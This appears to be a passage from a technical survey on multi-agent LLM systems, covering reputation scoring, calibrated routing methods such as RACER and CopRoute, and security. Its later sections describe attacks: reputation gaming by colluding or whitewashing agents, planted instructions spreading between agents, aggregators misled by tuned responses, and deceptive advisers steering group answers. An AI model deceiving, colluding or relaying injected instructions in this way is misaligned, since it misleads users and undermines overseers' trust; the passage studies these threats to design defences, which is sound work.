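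CCI measures how well previously accepted claims support the new ones. AGR is the answer's average agreement with the other two answers, and CDS measures how far the answer would shift the stored context. The system selects the answer with the highest score, and only that answer can update the memory. If it would shift the context too far, the system restores an earlier version.

GT-MCP chooses among answers that agents have already given, so it doesn't reduce the number of agents activated. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) also acts after the agents have responded, weighting each answer by that agent's past contributions.

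The test ran for 500 turns, 172 of which contained an attack. No attack succeeded against GT-MCP. With a single model, attacks succeeded on 17.8% of all turns, or about half of the attacked turns. Majority voting reduced this to 9.6% of all turns. Removing the drift term CDS raised GT-MCP's attack success rate to 4.5%, a larger increase than removing any other component caused.

However, the paper's definition excludes any attack that triggers a memory recovery. In two turns, GT-MCP chose an answer that shifted the context so far that it had to restore the memory. The published algorithm still returns such an answer to the user, so the zero measures what stayed in memory more than what users might have read. The paper defines drift as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 1, but reports a median drift of 27.63 for those two turns, so it must have used some other measure.

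GT-MCP also assumes that at most one of the three models is compromised. Suppose two compromised models give the same wrong answer and the honest one disagrees. If agreement runs from 0 to 1, each compromised model gets an AGR of 0.5 and the honest model gets 0. The honest model would score higher overall only if the other two terms outweighed this gap.

### How agents can earn trust dishonestly

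Agents can agree on a wrong answer even without an attack, since models with similar training can make the same mistake. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for debates between agents, limits the combined influence of agents that share an underlying model. This helps when a provider lists the same model under several names, but two different models can still make the same mistake.

Collusion to inflate ratings predates language models. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

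An agent can also alternate between good and bad conduct, a tactic that *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls oscillation. Under the smoothing rule above, with a cutoff of 0.5, an agent that has reached 0.9 can misbehave five times, behave well for fifteen rounds to get back to 0.9, and repeat the cycle. A quarter of its acts are harmful, but its score never falls below the cutoff. With heavier penalties, the agent must behave well for longer to recover its score, but only if the system detects the bad acts.

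An agent can erase a bad record by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. With the beta mean, any agent with more bad outcomes than good ones gains by whitewashing, because a newcomer starts at 0.5. The lower bound largely removes this incentive. An agent with two good outcomes and eight bad ones has a lower bound of 0.08, slightly above a newcomer's 0.05. But honest newcomers then start with almost no trust, which is hard to avoid when new identities are easy to create.

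When identities are easy to create, one attacker can also pose as many satisfied customers, which is called a Sybil attack. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single language model that runs several seller accounts and words each listing differently to hide that the offers are equivalent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found ratings that look manufactured in real registries that use ERC-8004, a standard for publishing agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. On Ethereum, 81% of the validly registered agents that offered a service had feedback that the researchers flagged as coming from Sybil accounts. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. Flagging doesn't prove fraud, but it most affected the agents that looked most useful, which a router is likely to pick.

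Identity binding attaches a record to an identity that the agent can't easily replace. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents have authenticated identities they can't change. *AGNT2* (2026) proposes a deposit for each identity, so an attacker who creates 50 fake partners must lock up 50 deposits. It also gives more weight to agents with varied partners. The deposit must exceed what an attacker could gain from the fake reputation, which is hard to estimate if the target is a hospital's patient records.

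Other designs base trust on who vouches for whom. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by following payments outward from the providers a buyer already trusts. It used 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. But the average payment was about nine cents, so an attacker after one valuable query might find the price acceptable. *Fortytwo* (2025) has agents rank each other's answers, and gives less weight to pairs that support each other much more than expected. This could also penalize two honest agents that are often right together.

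A provider can still replace the model behind a bound identity, so a careful system would restart the agent's record after every such change and treat the agent as new. An orchestrator's trust may also depend on the model name an agent displays, not just on its record.

### Agents without a record

A router that picks only trusted agents never learns about the others. Suppose the pool contains the agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones, and a newcomer that would succeed 95% of the time. The newcomer starts lower on both the mean and the lower bound, so the router never calls it and its score never changes. The caution that protects the hospital makes this cold-start problem worse. The router could favour agents with short records to learn about them, but it would then send real queries to the least-tested agents.

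*Contextual Trust Evaluation for Robust Coordination in Large Language Model Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a preprint, describes a system in which new agents can build up trust in supporting roles. They start with a score of 0.50 and need 0.70 for a leading role. The score combines success (weighted 0.40), quality of interaction (0.35) and consistency (0.25). In tests with GPT-4 agents, the system completed 87.4% of tasks, compared with 71.5% with fixed roles.

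These results don't show how well it handles newcomers, because the reported scores for strong, medium and weak agents start at 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, even though the stated starting score is 0.50 for everyone. All the agents in the tests also cooperated. The consistency term rewards low variation in outcomes, so an agent that fails every task still earns the full 0.25.

A router can gather evidence with less exposure by testing agents on harmless queries. The hospital could send the newcomer questions about invented patients and compare its responses with the known answers. Four successes in a row would give the newcomer a lower bound of 0.55, enough to overtake the agent with eight successes in ten. *Fortytwo* also uses tests with known answers. If an agent's reputation falls too low, the system sets it to zero and requires the agent to pass a full test again.

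Ruling out rare misconduct takes many more trials. After 100 faultless trials, the lower bound is 0.97, so the agent could still fail on about three in every 100 queries. Raising the bound to 0.99 takes about 300 faultless trials. A malicious agent might also recognise the invented patients and behave well until it receives a real record, in which case no number of trials would expose it.

Keeping separate scores for each kind of task stops an agent from using trust earned on easy work to get sensitive work. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes such profiles because a language-model agent's reliability varies with context. But each score then rests on less evidence. An agent with 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones has a lower bound of 0.73, but if those outcomes are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each score has only eight good and two bad outcomes, and the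 bound falls to 0.53. The router could raise the bound by pooling evidence from similar tasks, but it would have to decide which tasks are similar, and a clean record on drug-interaction questions may be a poor predictor of how an agent handles a request to send the patient's file.

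## How many agents should be called, and which ones together?

Suitability and trust scores rank the agents in a pool, but they don't determine how many the pharmacist's system should call. If it calls only the top agent, it gets a wrong answer whenever the ranking is wrong. Each extra agent raises the chance that at least one answer is right, but it also requires another run and gives another party the patient's record.

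### RACER: small sets with a limit on misses

Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem. For a query $x$, let $G(x)$ be the models in the pool that would answer correctly and $C(x)$ the active subset. The *misrouting risk* is the probability that the two have no member in common. The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$, and the router should solve

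$$\min_C \; \mathbb{E}\,|C(x)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(C(x)\cap G(x)=\varnothing\big)\le\alpha$$

It should call as few models as possible on average, while including at least one right model on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of queries.

RACER uses an existing router without retraining it. The router gives each model a score $f(x,m)$, which is higher when the model is more likely to answer correctly. RACER computes $s(x,m) = 1 - f(x,m)$ and calls every model whose $s$ is at or below a cutoff $\lambda$. If three models have router scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their values of $s$ are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so a cutoff of 0.5 selects the first two and a cutoff of 0.75 selects all three. The sets are nested, because raising the cutoff can add models but never removes one. The miss rate therefore never increases as the cutoff rises, so RACER can find the right cutoff with a simple search.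 Hao and colleagues call this version RACER-P. A variant, RACER-G, replaces $s$ with the gap between a model's score and the highest score for that query.

To handle queries that no model in the pool answers correctly, RACER adds an imaginary "null model" to the pool, which counts as the right choice only when every real model is wrong. Its score is one minus the highest real score. If the three models score 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the null model scores 0.8 and its $s$ is 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the null model enters the set, and the system declines to answer.

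To set the cutoff, the operator runs the whole pool on $n$ calibration queries and grades the answers. For each query, RACER finds the lowest $s$ among the models that answered correctly, because any cutoff below that value would have missed them all. It then picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{\text{misses}(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 99 calibration queries and $\alpha = 0.05$, (misses + 1)/100 must not exceed 0.05, so RACER can accept at most four misses. It sorts the 99 lowest values, one from each query, and uses the 95th as the cutoff.

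The extra 1 accounts for the next query, whose result is still unknown. If that query comes from the same source as the calibration queries, its lowest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. RACER misses only if the value lands in one of the top five places, a 5% chance. Even with no misses, the left-hand side can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% limit needs at least 19 calibration queries and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

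The null model weakens this guarantee. If the set contains the null model and two real ones, the system ignores the null model and answers from the other two. When no model in the pool can answer correctly, the user gets a wrong answer, but the query still counts as a success under RACER because the null model was in the set.

### How much accuracy RACER adds

Hao and colleagues tested RACER with seven open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, CMMLU (a Chinese-language exam) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the calibration worked as intended, and the average misrouting risk was between 9.3% and 10.1% in every setting.

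The system combined the selected models' answers into a final answer by majority or weighted vote. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across the four benchmarks for three base routers, with and without RACER-P on top.

| Base router | Router alone | With RACER-P |
|---|---|---|
| MLPR | 57.0 | 60.6 |
| KNNR | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| RouterDC | 60.9 | 62.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.6 points for RACER is over MLPR, the weakest router. MLPR's scores match MetaMath-Mistral-7B's exactly on all four benchmarks, so it apparently sent every query to that model. RACER gained 1.4 and 1.2 points over the two routers that did choose between models.

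RACER's best result, an average of 62.1%, was also 5.0 points above the best single model's 57.1%. But an operator who knows which kind of question is coming could match that average with one call per question, by using the best model for each benchmark. Those models scored 75.1% on GSM8K, 64.6% on MMLU, 51.2% on CMMLU and 57.6% on ARC-Challenge. RACER beat them only on GSM8K, where it reached 77.9%.

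RACER-P compares more favourably with a vote among all seven models. It was more accurate in 10 of 12 combinations of benchmark and router, by up to 4.49 points, and used up to 58.6% fewer calls. But a full vote is a weak baseline for this pool. On GSM8K, four of the seven models got fewer than half the questions right, so the weak models could outvote the strong ones.

Hao and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ and the voting method to maximise accuracy on separate validation data. The best $\alpha$ was typically 1% to 3% on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and 5% to 10% on CMMLU. An operator who sets $\alpha$ for safety reasons may get a smaller gain. Some of the weighted votes used another model to rate every answer, and RACER's set size doesn't include those runs. In the hospital, the rating model would be one more model that receives the query.

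### Why the best individuals can make a poor set

RACER scores each model separately, so it can select several that answer the same queries correctly. Suppose agent A answers queries 1 to 8 of ten correctly, B answers 1 to 7, and C answers only 1, 2, 9 and 10. A and B are the two best agents, but together they cover only eight queries, while A and the much weaker C cover all ten.

*CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) proves that ranking models one by one gives the best set of every size if their failures on a given query are independent. When failures are correlated, the best set may leave out the best individual models. A is wrong on 20% of queries, B on 30% and C on 60%. If their failures were independent, A and B would both be wrong on 6% of queries, and A and C on 12%. In fact, A and B are both wrong on 20%, and A and C are never wrong together.

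Models with similar training data or architecture tend to fail on the same queries. Two drug-interaction agents that share an underlying model may overlook the same rare interaction. An agent that only searches the patient's record for past reactions would score badly on most pharmacology questions, but it might catch a problem that both drug-interaction agents miss.

### CopRoute: ordering agents by what the others miss

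CopRoute first uses a "design" set of graded queries to put the models in a fixed order. It starts with the model that answers the most queries correctly, then picks the model that correctly answers the most of the remaining queries, and so on. This method is greedy because each step takes the largest immediate gain. In the example, it picks A, then C, then B.

For each new query, CopRoute decides how far down the order to go. The router estimates the probability $\hat p_j(x)$ that the model in place $j$ will answer correctly. The estimated probability that the first $k$ models all fail is

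$$r_k(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\big(1-\hat p_j(x)\big)$$

CopRoute adds models until $1 - r_k$, the estimated chance that at least one model in the set is right, exceeds the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.85 and the router gives model A a 0.8 chance of being right and model C a 0.4 chance. A alone is below the cutoff, so CopRoute adds C. That raises the estimate to 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, and CopRoute stops. If the router gave A 0.95, CopRoute would use A alone. If it gave A 0.3 and C 0.2, the estimate for both would be only 0.44, so CopRoute would add B too. Unlike a cascade, CopRoute makes these decisions before any model runs.

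The product assumes that models fail independently, although the ordering is used because their failures are correlated. Kasa and colleagues tried to correct the product using joint failure rates from the design data. The correction made no difference in 12 of 20 comparisons, and in one it added 5.6 calls per query. Few design queries cause a whole group of models to fail, so the estimates of joint failure are noisy. The default version therefore uses the plain product and accounts for correlation only through the order.

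CopRoute then sets its cutoff on a separate calibration set with the same formula as RACER, but without a null model. It counts a miss whenever every called model is wrong, even if no model in the pool could have answered. This matches the definition of misrouting risk above, and Kasa and colleagues point out that RACER controls a different quantity. Under this stricter definition, some targets can't be met. If the whole pool fails on 10 of 99 calibration queries, the formula gives 11/100 even with every model active, so no cutoff can meet a 5% limit, and CopRoute reports that it can't certify the target.

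Kasa and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the position of the first right model in CopRoute's order, averaged over the design queries. The order A, C, B has an average of 1.2, because the first right model comes first for eight queries and second for two. The order A, B, C has an average of 1.4. CopRoute's average is at most four times the best possible average, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit is loose, since CopRoute's average could be 8 when the best is 2. It also applies only to the design queries, so the experiments are better evidence of how CopRoute performs on new ones.

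The experiments used recorded answers on ten datasets, four with a pool of 11 models and six with pools of 100 to 500. At the same certified risk, CopRoute made a median of 24% fewer calls than RACER-G and up to 79% fewer. With the pools of 11 and 100 models, it made the fewest calls of any method on nine datasets at a 5% risk limit and on eight at 10%. The largest savings were on hard reasoning tasks. On MuSR, with a pool of 100 and a 10% limit, CopRoute called 12.7 models per query and RACER-G called 44.6.

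Stricter limits on misrouting risk can require calling many more models. On MMLU, with 11 models available, CopRoute called an average of 3.0 per query at a 10% limit and 7.75 at 5%. RACER-G called 5.6 and 8.7, so CopRoute's advantage was smaller at the stricter limit. A hospital that halved its permitted misrouting risk could end up sending the record to more than twice as many agents.

Most of the saving comes from the order in which models are called. When Kasa and colleagues ranked models by accuracy alone and left the rest of CopRoute unchanged, the method needed up to 27 more calls on MuSR. But an order learned on one dataset may not suit another. Among the four datasets with 11 models, using another dataset's order added at most 2.1 calls, but on MuSR it added 24 to 43. The hospital would therefore need graded examples that resemble its own queries, and every agent in the pool would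 have to answer them. If the examples were real cases, calibration would expose those records to the whole pool.

### The co-failure ceiling

No choice of agent can help when every agent is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), by Josef Chen, uses $\beta$ for the share of queries on which this happens. Any system that returns one member's answer has an accuracy of at most $1-\beta$, whether it uses a router, a vote or a cascade. Its gain over the best single model is at most

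$$\Pr(\text{best model wrong})-\beta$$

In a pool of A and B, $\beta$ is 20%, so the ceiling is 80%, which A already reaches alone. Adding C lowers $\beta$ to zero and makes a gain of up to 20 points possible. A system that writes a new answer from several others, as LLM-Blender does, could in principle exceed the ceiling.

$\beta$ can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models' errors, which researchers often use to describe a pool. The table shows which agents fail on each of four queries in two pools.

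| Query | Wrong agents, first pool | Wrong agents, second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | none |
| 2 | X | X, Y |
| 3 | Y | X, Z |
| 4 | Z | Y, Z |

In both pools, each agent fails on two queries and each pair fails together on one, so every pairwise statistic is the same. But $\beta$ is 25% in the first pool and zero in the second, so to find $\beta$ an operator has to count the queries on which every agent fails.

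Josef Chen measured $\beta$ for 67 models from 21 providers. In June 2026 he reported that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, which gave a $\beta$ of 5.2%. He withdrew that figure in September. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the study's companion page, traces 16 of the 17 failures to grading defects and one to a truncated answer. In one grading defect, the reference answer was written as "x=5", a form that no response could match. After the audit, $\beta$ was zero on MATH-500, the other mathematics sets, the GPQA science questions and the competition programming problems. Only one question in the study, from MMLU-Pro, still had no correct answer from any model, and the reviewers judged it ambiguous.

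The formula for the ceiling is still valid, but the evidence no longer shows that every leading model fails on many of the same questions. The best model's score on MATH-500 rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, so choosing the right model for every question could add only about 1.2 points. Finding no question among 330 that every model got wrong is still compatible with a true $\beta$ of about 1%. These results also come from a pool of 67 models, and a set of three can all fail on questions that one of the other 64 would have answered correctly.

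Grading errors would also distort the calibration of RACER and CopRoute. With the faulty grades, the whole pool missed 17 of 330 questions. Since (17 + 1)/331 is 5.4%, CopRoute would have reported that a 5% limit was impossible, although the correct grades show that it could be met.

### Getting the right answer out of the set

At least one of A and C is right on each of the ten queries in the example, but the aggregator has to choose between them when they disagree. Both are right on queries 1 and 2. They disagree on the other eight, where A is right six times and C twice. If the aggregator picks the right answer in a disagreement with probability $p$, it gets $2 + 8p$ queries right on average. A alone gets eight right, so adding C helps only if $p$ is above 0.75.

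With a weak aggregator, the redundant pair is the better choice. A and B disagree only on query 8, so they get $7 + p$ right. If the aggregator guesses at random, A and B score 7.5, while A and C score 6. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) calls this the "selection bottleneck" and derives a threshold for how good the aggregator must be before a diverse team is worth having.

Majority voting often falls below the threshold. Only one of A, B and C is right on each of queries 8, 9 and 10. If the other two give the same wrong answer each time, the vote fails on all three queries and scores seven, one fewer than A alone. In the June study, which covered all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, majority voting on hard questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. When the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat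 three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Josef Chen obtained both results before the grading audit, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Kasa and colleagues also measured the accuracy of final answers on MMLU. The table gives their results for a 10% risk limit, with two uncalibrated policies for comparison.

| Policy | Models called | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries |
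|---|---|---|---|
| CopRoute | 3.0 | 80.97% | $1.90 |
| RACER-G | 5.6 | 80.18% | $3.55 |
| Every model | 11.0 | 80.19% | $4.47 |
| Best single model | 1.0 | 81.39% | $1.43 |

The best single model was cheaper and more accurate than either certified method, but it was wrong on 18.6% of queries, so it couldn't meet the 10% limit. CopRoute's sets contained a right answer about 90% of the time, but the system returned a right answer only 81% of the time. Tightening the limit to 5% lowered accuracy to 80.44%, despite the extra calls.

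These results follow because the system in the experiment returned the answer from the called model with the highest router score. The router computed those scores before any model ran, so the system could have called only that model and returned the same answer. The other calls added cost and, in a real system, would add exposure to attack. Calling more than one model is useful only if something or someone later compares the answers, such as a verifier, a program that tests code, or a pharmacist who reads both recommendations.

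### Where the guarantee stops

The limit on misrouting risk applies to the average over all queries. Suppose 90% of the hospital's queries are routine and the router misses on 1% of them. The other 10% concern rare drug combinations, and the router misses on 41% of those. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, which satisfies the limit. An operator could calibrate the two groups separately, but each group would need enough graded queries of its own.

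The limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might draw. With 99 queries and four permitted misses, about 44% of possible calibration sets give a cutoff whose true risk is above 5%, and about one in 20 gives a risk above 9%. With 999 queries, one in 20 gives a risk above about 6%. An operator who needs confidence in one deployment therefore needs either a lower $\alpha$ or far more than the minimum of 19 queries.

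New queries must also resemble the calibration queries. In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested a similar guarantee in a cascade of four models that had to limit the share of poor answers it accepted to 5%. The measured share was 4.2% under normal conditions and 8.1% after the subject area changed. In CopRoute's tests, Kasa and colleagues found that, for every method, a cutoff from one dataset gave too high a risk on another until they recalibrated it. The cutoff also needs recalibration when an agent's underlying model or tools change.

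An attacker with access to the system has no reason to send typical queries. They can try different questions until one defeats every agent the router selects, then send that question repeatedly. The misrouting risk on those queries would be close to 100%, and the calibration would not show this because its data contained nothing similar. Misrouting risk also doesn't account for the other agents in the set, so a set with one right agent counts as a success even if it also includes a compromised agent.

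## Does calling fewer agents reduce the risk of attack?

Whether calling fewer agents is safer depends on what a compromised agent can do and how the aggregator combines the outputs. If one agent can do the damage by itself, for example by emailing a patient's record to an attacker, calling fewer agents lowers the risk. If it can do damage only by changing the final answer, calling more agents can lower the risk, because the uncompromised agents can outvote or correct it. When agents read each other's messages, an attack can also spread between them, and it can reach more agents in a larger group.

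### When one agent can do the damage alone

Suppose every agent the hospital calls can open the patient's record and reach the internet. One compromised agent is then enough for a leak, and no later vote can undo it. If each agent has an independent probability $p$ of being compromised on a given query, the probability that at least one of $K$ agents is compromised is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 10%, this is 34% for 4 agents and 88% for 20.

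The same formula applies to actions if the system carries out anything a single agent proposes. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied this rule in a self-hosted system whose agents can run commands and control a browser. Attacks compromised the system in 24% of trials with one agent, 57% with three, 75% with five and 86% with seven. The figures for one and seven agents each come from 800 trials.

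The formula's predictions for the three larger groups, 56%, 75% and 85%, are suspiciously close to the results. The agents ran on only three models, so some agents in the group of seven must have shared a model, and an attack that works on one agent often works on others using the same model. This overlap would have kept the result for seven agents below 85%. The paper evaluates each agent independently and then combines the results, which may explain the match. The experiment therefore illustrates the formula more than it tests it.

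Changing the rule for acting could reduce the risk more than removing agents. If the same seven agents could act only when a majority agreed, and their failures were independent, the risk would be about 6%, a quarter of the risk with one agent acting alone.

### When the harm has to pass through the answer

Now suppose the agents have no tools and can't see each other's messages. Each one recommends a dose, and the majority decides. An attacker must control more than half of the agents to change the dose. The table assumes the same independent 10% chance that the attacker controls each agent.

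| Agents called | At least one compromised | Majority compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.3% |

Calling five agents instead of one makes it four times as likely that at least one is compromised, but less than a tenth as likely that compromised agents form a majority and control the answer. Adding agents reduces the risk of a compromised majority only while each agent's chance of being compromised is below 50%. Above that, it increases the risk.

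Mistakes by honest agents weaken the protection of a majority vote, because an attacker needs to compromise fewer agents when some honest ones are already wrong. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and every wrong vote supports the attacker's answer. If one of three agents is compromised, the vote is right only when both honest agents are right, which happens 64% of the time, compared with 80% for a single honest agent. If one of five is compromised, at least three of the four honest agents must be right, which happens 82% of the time.

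Requiring more agents to agree gives an attacker less control over the answer but makes it easier to block one. If three agents must all agree before the system changes a prescription, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are compromised, but a 27% chance that at least one is compromised and can stop any change. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups with a controlled share of malicious agents and found that most failures came from not reaching agreement rather than from agreeing on an invalid value. A pharmacist can see that an answer is missing but may not notice a wrong dose.

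In many systems, a language model reads the responses and writes a summary instead of counting votes, so one persuasive response can have more influence than a single vote. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, tested this and several other aggregation rules on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system had four groups of ten agents. For each task, two agents in one group were malicious and returned responses tuned to mislead the aggregator.

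When the attacker knew the honest responses, the aggregation rule and the model behind it, attacks on the existing rules succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. Without this knowledge, attacks on the summary rule still made the final answer wrong in 61% of the news tasks and produced the attacker's chosen answer in 49%. A majority vote among ten agents, two of them malicious, would have given the right answer if at least six of the eight honest agents agreed on it.

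Votes are hard to count when every response is worded differently, so Wang, Chen and Gong designed SecMAS, a rule that compares meanings. It turns each response into a vector and picks the response most similar to a large enough group of the others. SecMAS cut attack success to nearly zero, even against attackers who knew the rule.

There are two reasons to expect weaker results in practice. First, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the tasks and reference answers, generated the new attacks and judged whether they succeeded, so any blind spot in that model would affect the whole test. Second, similarity of meaning is a crude measure when one number matters, because two recommendations that differ only in saying 5 mg or 50 mg could have very similar vectors.

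### How shared weaknesses undo a vote

The benefit of voting depends on agents failing separately. Suppose half of each agent's 10% risk comes from a flaw they all share, so one planted instruction compromises all of them on 5% of queries. The chance of a compromised majority is then 5.8% with three agents and 5.1% with five, and it can't fall below 5% however many agents the hospital adds. If the agents share the whole risk, voting leaves the chance at 10%.

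Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They also describe "conformity bias", where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Agents built on different models can therefore still fail together if they see each other's answers before voting.

Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect when any one agent can do the damage. If all the agents fall for exactly the same attacks, the risk of a leak is 10% whether the hospital calls 4 agents or 20. Varied models give an attacker more chances to find one that fails. Variety therefore helps most among agents that only advise, and can increase the risk among agents that can send data or change records.

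### When agents infect one another

If every agent can message every other, $K$ agents have $K(K-1)$ directed links, so 4 agents have 12 links and 20 agents have 380. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) describes the simplest model of how an infection spreads, in which each compromised agent infects $d$ others and the infection can reach up to $d^h$ agents after $h$ steps. If $d$ is 3, that limit is 27 agents after three steps, which is more than the pool of 20.

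The average number of agents that each compromised agent infects matters more than the number of links, because not every message infects its reader. An infection tends to die out when this average is below 1 and to spread when it is above 1. If a compromised agent has a 10% chance of infecting each of the others, it infects 0.3 agents on average in a group of 4 and 1.9 in a group of 20.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimated a similar spread number for unsupported claims. As the number of agents increased from three to twelve, the spread number rose from 0.89 to 1.31 and the hallucination rate from 0.094 to 0.157. If every agent could message every other, the number of links rose from 6 to 132, so the risk grew much more slowly than the number of links. A defence that limited the influence of unreliable agents kept the spread number below 1 even with twelve agents.

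Agents may also be more likely to follow an instruction when it comes from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models with access to a computer's command line would run malicious software. Seventeen did so when the instruction was in the user's prompt, 15 when it was in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when it came from another agent. These figures count the models that an attack could compromise, not how often attacks succeeded, and the models date from mid-2025.

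The hospital's own generalist has no web access, so a hostile page can't reach it directly. But if the outside specialist reads the page and passes on the page's instruction, the generalist may follow it. Jamshidi's exposure formula scores each agent's own vulnerabilities but leaves out those of the agents whose output it reads.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that such attacks also work on Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding systems. An attacker only needs write access to a repository or other data that an agent reads. The paper concludes that a system's safety largely tracks that of its weakest model. It proposes passing on the original context with each agent's output so that the next agent can check the output. For web research, that would mean forwarding the page along with the specialist's summary, which could also expose the orchestrator to the planted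 instruction.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how group size affects an attacker's influence in a discussion. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), increasing the number of benign agents from four to eight generally reduced a single attacker's success, because each benign agent then heard from more benign agents. In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), a covert agent subtly misrepresented the task to a team writing programs, and accuracy fell from 56% to 31% as the team grew from three agents to six.

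Part of that fall may be unrelated to the attack. *Can AI Agents Agree?* cites a separate study in which coordination between agents got worse as the network grew. The tasks also differ. An attacker in a discussion adds one opinion among many, whereas a misunderstanding about what a program should do can spread to every agent's work. *Who's the Mole?* also found that accuracy fell as discussion among three agents increased from one round to four, so limiting the discussion may help even when the number of agents stays the same.

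The attacker's position also matters. An attacker at the centre of a star-shaped network, where every message passes through one agent, succeeded about twice as often as one elsewhere. The orchestrator is often at the centre. Routing all messages through it reduces the number of links, but a compromised orchestrator can then reach every agent directly.

Infection also undermines the guarantees that engineers rely on when ordinary computers vote. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), these guarantees depend on repeatable, checkable behaviour and a fixed number of faulty members. Language models' outputs vary, and the number of compromised agents can grow during a task. A vote among five agents withstands two compromised ones, but not if those two compromise a third agent before the vote.

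One way to contain an infection is to limit which messages agents receive or rely on. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent evaluates its neighbours' messages itself instead of relying on the confidence they report, and the network's design limits how far malicious agents can spread their influence. The hospital could go further and have five agents answer without seeing each other's messages. It could still take a vote, but an infection would have no direct path from one agent to another.

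### What one deceptive agent does to a group

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on deception. It studies a "mixture of agents" with seven members in three layers. Three agents answer the query, three more read those answers and write their own, and the last combines the second set into a final answer.

One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The first six agents acted as advisers who could read the passage, while the aggregator had to rely on their arguments. Wolf and colleagues gave truthful advisers the correct answer and told deceptive advisers to argue for a particular wrong answer and against the correct one. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the aggregator was Llama 3.1 in each of three sizes, given in billions of parameters.

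| Deceptive advisers | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| 1 of 6 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| 3 of 6 | 23.0 | 39.2 | 43.0 |
| 4 of 6 | 12.7 | 29.4 | 34.3 |
| No advisers | 32.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 |

The group did far better than the aggregator alone when one adviser was deceptive, but worse when three were, even though half the advisers were truthful and knew the answer. This drop below the aggregator alone occurred at every aggregator size. Larger aggregators resisted deception better, but most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

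The position of the deceptive advisers mattered as well as their number. With the 70-billion-parameter aggregator, three deceptive advisers in the first layer cut accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer cut it only to 64.2%. The second-layer advisers read truthful responses first, which made their arguments less deceptive. When Wolf and colleagues made them ignore those responses, the deception became stronger.

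A single deceptive adviser did the most damage when each adviser saw a different part of the passage. With Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% the model reached without advisers. The other advisers could not check claims about parts they hadn't read. The hospital would have a similar problem if only one agent could open the patient's record. This would limit leaks, but no other agent could check whether that agent had reported the record accurately.

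A second test used 805 open-ended questions and measured how often a judge preferred the group's answer to one from GPT-4. One deceptive agent cut this rate from 49.2% to 37.9%, slightly below the 38.1% the aggregator scored alone. A larger aggregator didn't reduce the damage on this test, so the hospital can't count on a stronger model to detect deception.

The reading test probably overstates the benefit of healthy groups, because real advisers don't receive the correct answer in advance. It may also overstate how well a group copes with one deceptive member, since honest advisers who make mistakes would sometimes support the deceptive one.

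Removing the deceptive adviser's response from the final step raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though it also removed that adviser's part of the passage. The size of the gain depended on the aggregator and the type of deception.

An operator can sometimes defend against deceptive agents without knowing which ones they are. One defence that Wolf and colleagues tested splits the last three responses into two clusters by meaning and discards the smaller one. In the hardest reading test, this raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. The defence needs at least three responses, because if the router calls only two agents and they disagree, neither is in the minority.

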